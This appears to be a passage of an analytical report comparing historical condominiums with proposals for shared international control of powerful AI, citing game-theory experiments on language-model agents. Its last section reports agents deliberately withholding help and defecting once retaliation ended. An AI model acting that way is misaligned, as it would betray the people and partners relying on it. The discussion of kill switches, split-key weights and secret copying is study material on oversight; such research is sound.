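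Argentina and Chile reached a similar result in a much more dangerous dispute over the Beagle Channel, near Cape Horn. They came close to war in 1978 and then accepted mediation by the Pope. Their 1984 treaty drew a definite boundary, and Chile agreed to let Argentine ships follow a special route through its internal waters with a Chilean pilot. At most three Argentine warships may use it at once. The boundary and the rights of passage gave each country the access it needed without a joint administration.

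Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan have tried the opposite of a condominium. According to the encyclopedia article *Condominium (international law)*, they made a strip of road on their border neutral, and a Kyrgyz politician said it would belong to neither side.

A territory's low value therefore does not explain why states choose to share it. The partners usually had another reason not to divide the territory or leave it to one state. British and French settlers lived side by side in the New Hebrides, Britain and the United States wanted the same runway on Canton, and nobody knew which half of the Neutral Zone held more oil.

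### How condominiums end

We can learn little about the partners from how long a condominium lasted unless we also know what ended it. The table sorts the eleven main cases that have ended, plus Bergedorf and Oregon.

| How sharing ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| One partner seized the territory | Cyprus, Moresnet, Schleswig-Holstein |
| An outsider conquered it | Maastricht, Swiss common bailiwicks |
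| The partners divided it | Samoa, Oregon |
| One partner sold or traded its share | Bergedorf, Sakhalin |
| It became independent or joined a new state | Andorra, Canton and Enderbury, New Hebrides, Sudan |

Independence is the most common ending and one of the least informative, because it does not show how long the partners would otherwise have kept sharing. Britain and France kept their agreement over the New Hebrides for 74 years, until the islands became independent at a time when Britain was giving up most of its remaining colonies. The agreement might otherwise have lasted another ten years or another two hundred. Similarly, when a patient in a medical trial moves abroad, the doctors know that the patient lived at least until then, but not how much longer. Counting independence as a failure makes sharing look too fragile, but counting it as a success assumes that the partners would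 have continued to cooperate.

Trouble between the partners can also hasten independence. In 1953 Britain and Egypt agreed to let the Sudanese decide their own future, partly because each wanted to prevent the other from controlling Sudan. When secessionists took over the island of Santo in 1980, just before the New Hebrides became independent, Britain and France sent troops but could not agree to use them against the rebels.

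Sales are more informative. Hamburg and Lübeck conquered the town of Bergedorf together in 1420 and held it jointly for almost 450 years. Nearby Hamburg clearly wanted the whole town by 1868, but it bought Lübeck's share for 200,000 Prussian thalers instead of taking it. Japan similarly traded its share of Sakhalin for the northern Kuril Islands. In both cases a partner with a use for the whole territory offered terms that the other accepted.

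Oregon shows that rising value can end sharing without either side seizing the territory. Joint occupation let Britain and the United States put off choosing a border for 28 years. American expansionists wanted all of it, up to 54°40′ north, while Britain wanted a border much further south, on the Columbia River. The treaty of 15 June 1846 extended the existing border along the 49th parallel to the coast, so both governments gave up land they had claimed.

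The end of joint rule in Maastricht reveals almost nothing about its two lords, because the French army that captured the city in 1794 removed both. The conquest of 1632 reveals more. That year the Dutch Republic took the city from Spain, whose king held the share of the dukes of Brabant. The Dutch had troops inside the walls, and their new partner, the prince-bishop of Liège, was Catholic and much weaker than they were. Yet they took over only Brabant's half and left the bishop his, and joint rule lasted another 162 years.

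Another approach is to count years of sharing and treat only a seizure by a partner as a failure. The fifteen main condominiums total about 2,660 years and had three seizures, or one every nearly 900 years. Four old cases (Andorra, Maastricht, the Swiss bailiwicks and Cyprus) account for two-thirds of those years. The eleven that began after 1815 total about 850 years and had two seizures, or one every 420 years or so.

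These rates are probably too low. They leave out Basil I's seven-year occupation of Cyprus, the expulsion of five cantons from Baden in 1712, and Britain's removal of Egyptian troops and officials from Sudan in 1924. Adding those three doubles the overall rate to about one in 440 years. Historians may also have missed condominiums that one partner destroyed early.

### What larger samples show about value

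Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying all disputed territories instead of only the shared ones. In *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001*, Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay catalogued 843 claims by one state to territory that another held, and scored each territory's value to both sides on a twelve-point scale. The scale covers resources, strategic position and inhabitants, as well as whether each side regarded the place as homeland, had ethnic or similar ties to it, or had governed it in the past two centuries.

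| Value of the territory | Number of claims | Led to a threat, display or use of force | Led to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (8–12 points) | 402 | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| Moderate (5–7) | 356 | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| Low (1–4) | 85 | 17.7% | 7.1% |

States were three times as likely to use or threaten force over the most valuable territories as over the least valuable, and more than five times as likely to kill people over them. The pattern holds when researchers allow for how democratic the two states are, how evenly matched they are and whether they have fought over the issue recently. In one such analysis, which covered rivers and coastal waters as well as land, the estimated chance of armed conflict in any year rose from about 1 per cent for the least valuable disputes to about 5 per cent for the most valuable. States were also more than twice as likely to try to settle the most valuable disputes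 peacefully.

This supports the low-stakes view in general but does not test it on condominiums. The data include only claims in which one state demands territory that another holds, so they leave out partners who are content to share. They also have no category for claims that ended in sharing. The scale does not measure stakes as defined here, since a dam would score highly even if the stronger partner already received most of the power.

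Force settled about a quarter of the 736 claims that had ended by 2001, counting treaties that confirmed the results of a war. Partners seized three of the eleven main condominiums that have ended, a similar proportion. Eleven cases are too few to rule out that sharing is safer than an ordinary dispute, but they give no sign that it is much safer.

Valuable territories may also differ from poor ones in other ways that lead to war. *Claimability in International Relations* (Kikuta 2026) addresses this problem by using records of more than 600,000 wells to compare what happened after oil discoveries with what happened where drillers found nothing. Companies choose where to drill, but among places with the same number of exploratory wells, it is close to random which ones turn out to hold a giant field. Discoveries in general had no significant effect on armed conflict between states. But in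 areas that more than one state could claim under international norms, they raised the likelihood of conflict by 11.69 percentage points, and the effect lasted for decades.

Kikuta's results imply that the discovery of oil in the Neutral Zone should have been dangerous, because a jointly owned territory is an extreme example of land that more than one state can claim. Yet Saudi Arabia and Kuwait divided the land and went on sharing the oil. Kikuta's explanation for why discoveries cause conflict is that oil installations are expensive and easy to attack, so states cannot safely develop a field until they have settled who owns it. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait already had equal rights when the companies struck oil. An agreement made before anyone knows what a territory is worth may therefore be easier to keep than one negotiated after a discovery.

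Other research casts doubt on value as an explanation. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that neither material nor ethnic value explains most escalation since 1945. They say that states often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that military officers seeking promotion are often behind the attempt. Altman's earlier article, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest after 1945*, finds that states have increasingly seized small areas with few people and no garrison, because this is less likely to start a war. Altman's data now cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College.

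A government may not fight for an empty island, and its rival may know that. This is a problem for the low-stakes view, which assumes that a partner who breaks the agreement will face serious consequences even when the territory is worth little. An undefended condominium could tempt one partner to seize it precisely because neither cares about it. Partners can reduce this danger by keeping a few officials or police there, as Britain and France did in the New Hebrides, so that nobody can take the territory without confronting them.

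Evidence from larger samples agrees with the evidence on distance from the small number of condominiums. Douglas Gibler's classification of territorial issue types in disputes between 1816 and 2001 shows that serious conflicts were overwhelmingly about bordering territory with disputed ownership. Remote territories were safer, but the states that disputed them may also have had less reason to fight in general.

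### Scoring the cases

The next table scores twelve cases on the factors the competing explanations rely on. The scores are rough judgements. The "Cost of breach" column describes the situation when sharing ended, or in 2026 if it continues, and the other columns describe most of the case's life. Sudan is missing because Britain governed it almost alone.

| Case | Value | Buffer | Remote | Simple rules | Cost of breach | Result |
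|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra | Low | No | No | Yes | High | Independent after 715 years |
| Baden (Swiss) | Low | No | No | Yes | High | Conquered by France after nearly 400 years |
| Pheasant Island | Low | No | No | Yes | High | Still shared |
| Canton and Enderbury | Medium | No | Yes | Yes | High | Joined Kiribati after 40 years |
| Cyprus | Medium | Yes | No | Yes | Low | Seized after nearly 300 years |
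| Gulf of Fonseca | Medium | No | No | No | High | Still shared |
| New Hebrides | Medium | Yes | Yes | No | High | Independent after 74 years |
| Samoa | Medium | Yes | Yes | No | High | Divided after 10 years |
| Itaipú | High | No | No | Yes | High | Still shared |
| Neutral Zone oil | High | No | No | Yes | High | Still shared |
| Moresnet | High, later low | No | No | No | Low | Seized after 99 years |
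| Schleswig-Holstein | High | No | No | Yes | Low | Seized after 2 years |

Andorra, Baden and Pheasant Island have identical scores. All three were poor and had simple rules, and seizing any of them would have had serious consequences, so any of these factors could explain why they lasted. A poor territory that enemies shared under simple rules would help separate the explanations, but the table contains none. More cases like these three would not help. Neither would Yacyretá, another dam on the Paraná, which Argentina and Paraguay have owned in equal shares since 1974, because it would score much the same as Itaipú.

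The effect of distance is just as hard to isolate. No partner seized any of the three remote territories, but the risk of a quarrel with a major naval power could also explain that. The three buffer condominiums each ended differently, so they don't support the idea that buffer value alone makes sharing last.

Cost of breach fits the outcomes best, as it did among the valuable territories. Itaipú, the Neutral Zone and Schleswig-Holstein score the same on every other factor, and only Schleswig-Holstein was seized. In the whole table, partners seized all three territories with a low cost of breach and none of the other nine. Chance would produce so exact a match only once in 220 times, but anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended, which could bias the scores. In two cases, evidence of a low cost predates the seizure, which gives some protection against hindsight. Prussia made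 its alliance against Austria two months before it marched into Holstein, and Germany invaded Belgium the year before it annexed Moresnet. Baden is a partial exception to the pattern because of the expulsions of 1712.

A state that would lose little by breaking the agreement does not necessarily seize the territory quickly. In Cyprus, the balance between the Byzantine and Arab fleets delayed a seizure for nearly three centuries. A comparison of condominiums should therefore record the balance of power separately, though it would be hard to assess without looking at who eventually won.

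The New Hebrides and Samoa also have identical scores, but the New Hebrides condominium lasted 74 years and Samoa's lasted ten. The table must therefore leave out something important, perhaps Samoa's third partner or the rival claimants to its throne.

Stefan Wolff's *Managing disputed territories, external minorities and the stability of conflict settlements* (2000) gives more weight to such local politics. Wolff compares Andorra and the New Hebrides with Alsace, the Saarland, South Tyrol and Northern Ireland, where governments chose other solutions. These included integration into one state, power-sharing between communities, and power-sharing with a permanent role for a neighbouring state. He uses the comparison to work out what a negotiated settlement needs to last, and intends the resulting criteria to help negotiators design settlements and notice early when one is failing.

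Residents can end an arrangement that the governments are willing to keep. In 1955 voters in the Saarland rejected a plan, agreed by France and West Germany, to place the region under a European commissioner, and it joined West Germany in 1957. Most explanations of why condominiums last concentrate on the partners and treat the residents as part of what the partners are competing for. The framework in Wolff (2003), *Disputed Territories*, includes the groups inside the territory as one of four sets of influences, alongside the state that governs the territory, the neighbouring state with ethnic ties to its minority, and the international setting.

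Wolff's cases fit the New Hebrides less well, because the islanders had no neighbouring state with ethnic ties to them. The sample is also favourable. Wolff presents Western Europe as a region with a good record of settling ethnic conflicts, and both condominiums in the comparison lasted for generations. Samoa or Schleswig-Holstein would have been a harder test of the criteria.

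## What the record implies for shared control of powerful AI

Samoa and Schleswig-Holstein were hard tests of joint rule because the partners were rivals and each wanted more than its share. Governments that tried to share control of powerful AI would probably face similar conditions. Some writers have proposed shared control, mostly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly every economically useful task that people can. They modelled their proposals on a satellite organisation and on company law. The comparison with condominiums is this report's own inference.

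### Two plans for owning AI together

The more detailed plan is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group describes as work in progress. Its model is Intelsat, which a group of governments founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. The AI project would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced computer chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join later.

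The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be based on equity, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what principles the AI should follow and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision but would need five other founders to pass one.

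Without the founders' agreement, the United States might be able to decide everything alone. The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves the agreement out and requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. If companies and individuals bought all the equity on sale, and only the countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, just over two-thirds.

An outside country that trained a very large model without permission would lose access to AI-related trade. The plan has separate safeguards against a breach by the United States, which Forethought worries might take full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that a trained model consists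 of, and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. The other founders would have to rely mostly on these technical safeguards, because the draft treaty counts enforcement as a major decision, which lets the United States veto any formal action against itself.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that investors around the world own shares in one or more AI companies. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. In Bostrom's example, each class A share carries one vote, each class B share carries ten and each class C share carries a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI.

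Wide ownership would not guarantee shared control under such a scheme. With Bostrom's illustrative figures, someone with 0.1% of the shares could outvote everyone else if theirs were class C and all the others class A. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread. The host government, probably the United States, could still forbid products or halt development.

The host government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell their shares. If it broke those promises, other governments could, as a last resort, seize any of the company's data centres on their own soil. Bostrom also suggests a mechanism for disabling important hardware remotely if enough keyholders approve.

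Both plans differ from agreed limits on AI systems that each party owns separately. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. In a statement the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A company that broke such a limit would be misusing its own system, whereas a partner that broke a sharing agreement would be taking something that belonged partly to others. Condominiums provide evidence only about the second kind of breach. Forethought's plan could face both, because members would share one project and also promise not to train very large models outside it without permission.

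### How AI differs from shared territory

Advanced AI could become valuable much faster than any shared territory did. Forethought projects that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade on current trends, and considers a scenario in which growth accelerates until economic output doubles every year. Growth can make sharing easier by making the partners' future income worth more, but it makes sharing harder if the asset also strengthens whoever seizes it. In the earlier model, a partner discounted the future by a tenth each year and expected to keep three-quarters of the asset's value after seizing it. To deter that partner, a breach had to bring a one-off loss of 2.75 times the asset's yearly value. If the value also grows by 10 per cent a year, the loss has to be about 25 times this year's value.

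Owning a shared territory seldom gave one partner a decisive advantage over the other. Holding Holstein did little to help Prussia defeat Austria. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project would evolve into a world government. If that is even roughly right, a partner that seized the project could expect to win any standoff that followed.

The two lords of Andorra dealt with a small version of this problem by agreeing not to use Andorran men against each other. Forethought's draft treaty has a similar provision, under which the AI's principles should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. But a partner that obtained the weights could try to retrain the AI. The draft requires models that nobody can realistically make unsafe, but it defines "unsafe" as risking loss of control of the AI or helping rogue actors, so a model retrained to serve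 one government might still count as safe.

Weights can also be copied without removing the original. Austria knew at once when Prussian troops entered Holstein, but a partner whose co-owner had secretly copied the weights might not find out for months, and the co-owner would benefit more the longer the copying went unnoticed. A commenter on an online copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* raises a related objection, that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading. Encryption would help, although someone might still steal the weights while a computer was using them. A thief would also need a large data centre to run a powerful model for many users, and data centres are much harder to hide than files.

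Whoever controls an AI system may gain advantages that last after it hands over control. In six months, a government could use the system to look for weaknesses in its partner's computer networks, design better chips or train a successor, all without staying past the end of its turn. The same applies to contractors. Forethought's project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and their staff would remember what they had learned even if the project collapsed.

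Whether a condominium lasted was more closely associated with how much a government would lose by breaking the agreement than with any other factor. With AI, that loss may be small compared with the gain. A government that expected AGI to give it lasting superiority might accept losing its allies and much of its trade, especially if AI could replace some of its imports.

Forethought suggests that countries close to being shut out of AGI might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. Such threats would deter anyone from seizing control more than a diplomatic protest would, but they would also bring back the temptation to strike first that makes buffers dangerous.

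The size of these differences depends on what governments believe about AI. Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet than to expect explosive change. Governments with modest expectations might treat a joint AI project much as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait treat the oil in the Neutral Zone, and argue mainly about terms.

### Which rules would still work

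Rotating control is poorly suited to AI. When a Swiss governor left Baden, he could keep the money he had collected but had to hand over the bailiwick to the next canton. A government ending its turn in charge of an AI project could keep a copy of the weights and everything it had discovered. Its partner would have good reason to fear letting it go first, and might refuse. Partners could still take turns chairing meetings. They could also divide computing time, which is as easy to measure as electricity, but they would have to agree on what each could use its share for.

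Joint staffing would be more useful, because partners would notice cheating sooner. British and French officials in the New Hebrides could watch each other, and engineers from several countries could do the same in a data centre. But giving more people access increases the number who could steal the weights, and Forethought lists weaker security among the drawbacks of an international project. Foreign staff also need the host's permission to stay, and the host could expel them as quickly as Britain expelled Egyptian officials from Sudan.

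An equal veto is stronger if the technology enforces it. A partner can ignore a legal veto, but it cannot use encrypted weights if it lacks part of the decryption key. Under Forethought's rule, any four of the nine founders could keep the weights locked by withholding their parts of the key. The rule gives no protection against a copy that someone has already decrypted.

Vetoes can also stop useful work. In the New Hebrides, slow administration mainly harmed the islanders, but a blocked AI project could fall behind outside competitors. If any of the nine founding governments could use a kill switch alone, each could halt the project to win a concession, much as Saudi Arabia gained leverage over Kuwait by stopping oil production. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown makes this harder, but then a government that seizes the project needs only a few allies to keep it running. Deadlock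 would have one advantage, because it would pause development, and Forethought wants developers to be able to pause for months at critical points.

Outside arbitration would work for ordinary disputes about fees, profits or access, as Britain and the United States intended on Canton. It would be too slow for a seizure. The arbitrators at Brčko took roughly three years and needed foreign troops to enforce their award. A court could order a government to return stolen weights but could not be sure that the government had deleted every copy. Arbitrators could help more by answering narrow questions in advance. Forethought's draft treaty, for example, lets an expert committee decide when the project has reached AGI.

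A neutral site would protect the hardware from both partners, but the host could seize it, and a weak host might be unable to defend it. A neutral site also wouldn't stop someone from taking the weights elsewhere. Forethought instead proposes putting half the data centres in the United States, to make the plan acceptable there and because electricity is generally cheaper. It would spread the rest among the other founders, giving each of them data centres to withhold. Withholding them would matter only if the American half could not run the AI alone.

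### Sharing what neither partner can run alone

Optimists can point out that states have already shared very valuable things. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the satellite organisation Intelsat is a better model for AI than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AI's main uses will probably be commercial. It treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. Intelsat began under interim agreements, with the United States holding a majority share, moved to permanent agreements in 1973, and remained an intergovernmental organisation until 2001.

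A satellite link between two countries needs a ground station at each end. The United States could have launched satellites alone, but it could not have sold international telephone calls without foreign telephone systems to connect them to. Seizing Intelsat would therefore have destroyed much of its value. Itaipú is similar because its powerhouse straddles the border. An AI system has no such natural need for a foreign partner once it has been built.

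Engineers could try to make the partners need each other to operate the system. Split keys, hardware that works only with several governments' approval, and data centres in several countries would make it harder for one partner to run it alone. If these safeguards were reliable, a partner that seized the data centres would have expensive machines it could not use, so it would gain less from seizing them even as AI became more valuable. This is the most promising way to apply the lesson of Itaipú, but it depends on security that can withstand a powerful government with physical access to the machines.

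The chip supply gives partners another way to deter each other from seizing the project. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that manufacturers need for advanced chips, and the Netherlands could stop supplying a country that seized the project. That would be a recurring loss, which deters a patient government better than a single penalty. But the effect would be weakest in the short term, because the country could keep using the chips it already had. An AI capable of nearly all human work might also help it replace the missing suppliers.

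Forethought's timetable makes this problem worse. Its draft treaty is interim, and members would agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought sensibly wants to avoid locking in decisions made before anyone understands the technology. But the other founders would then be negotiating after AGI existed, when their chips and talent might matter least and the United States might be at its strongest. They would do better to settle the most important protections before the project succeeds.

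A partner that already receives most of the benefit gains less by taking the rest, which is one reason Brazil has not seized Itaipú. With 52 per cent of the votes and half the computing power, the United States would have less reason to seize the project than an equal partner would. But the other eight founders would hold less than 2 per cent each on average. If their keys and switches failed, they could end up like Egypt in Sudan, with a formal share but little say in how the project was run.

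Bostrom adds a deterrent to breach that the old condominiums lacked. If wealthy and influential people in many countries owned shares in an AI company, a government that expropriated it would cost some of its own citizens money, and they would try to prevent that. A determined government could get around this by compensating its own citizens and taking only the foreigners' shares.

### Experiments with AI agents

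If partners let AI agents negotiate for them or run parts of a shared project, it would matter whether those agents cooperate less as the stakes rise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. Two copies of the same language model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got no penalty and the other got 10.

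The experimenters ran 10,000 games in five languages, multiplying the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change the incentives, for the same reason that the value of a shared asset cancelled out of the earlier model. A player who cared only about the penalties should therefore have cooperated equally often at every scale.

| Model | Cooperation at 0.01 | At 1 | At 1,000 | Range over all ten scales |
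|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 40.1% | 37.1–45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 57.6% | 65.3% | 43.8–68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 77.4% | 68.2% | 68.2–87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 41.6% | 41.1% | 39.9–49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 27.4–91.0% |

All five models changed their behaviour, but in different directions. GPT and Grok cooperated more at high stakes than at very low ones, while Gemini and Qwen cooperated somewhat less. The largest changes came at the low end, where the penalties were fractions or small numbers. Each model's cooperation rate at a scale of 1,000 was within 10 percentage points of its rate at a scale of 1, although Grok's dipped to 65 per cent at 100.

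These results may reflect the prompt's wording as much as the stakes. Each player was told that it was either cooperative or selfish, and Qwen cooperated in 80 per cent of rounds when told it was selfish but only 7 per cent when told it was cooperative. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation, and Han and colleagues suspect that Qwen and Grok took cooperation to mean helping the authorities instead of the other suspect. The penalties were also only numbers in a prompt, so nothing was at stake.

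*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that used the same game with penalties at three scales. GPT-4o defected more when the penalties were a tenth of their normal size, whereas Mistral Large defected more when they were ten times normal. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern, and in Vietnamese, with the smallest penalties, it appeared to misread the task and try to maximise its penalty.

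*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that higher stakes reduce cooperation. Buyl and colleagues asked models how much they would invest with a partner who might not return a share of the profit, and scored how trusting the answers were. Before any attempt to build trust, Gemini 2.0 scored 58 per cent at low stakes, 42 at medium and 33 at high. GPT-4o fell only from 79 to 71 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 75 at both low and high stakes. They conclude that the models collaborate readily, but mainly when the stakes are low and no distrust develops.

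Low stakes don't guarantee cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help each other without losing anything themselves. Some deliberately withheld help or tried to bargain with it, although sharing freely was the best strategy. The evidence is 8,807 of the agents' private thoughts, which show that these agents understood the task. Other agents did badly only because they were less competent.

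In another kind of game, raising the stakes made little difference. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to put 120 units together into a common fund. If they fell short, a catastrophe might destroy everything they had kept. Contributing was worthwhile for the group only if the chance of catastrophe was at least one half. Yet four of the five models tested contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero, and three of those four did so even at zero risk.

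In the same experiment, a single partner could cause the failure of a group that had planned to contribute exactly enough to reach the target. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When one Qwen3 agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, largely because Qwen3 usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups that contributed more than they needed could still reach the target despite such a shortfall.

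Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, also found some of the sharpest differences among 25 models in last rounds. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round. A partner in an AI project that could gain a permanent advantage would also face no retaliation, and Gemini's cooperation over nine rounds would have given no warning. Affonso tested the most advanced models only once in each condition, against opponents following fixed strategies, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Cooperation can also change quickly, falling among OpenAI's small models from 50.3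 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano.
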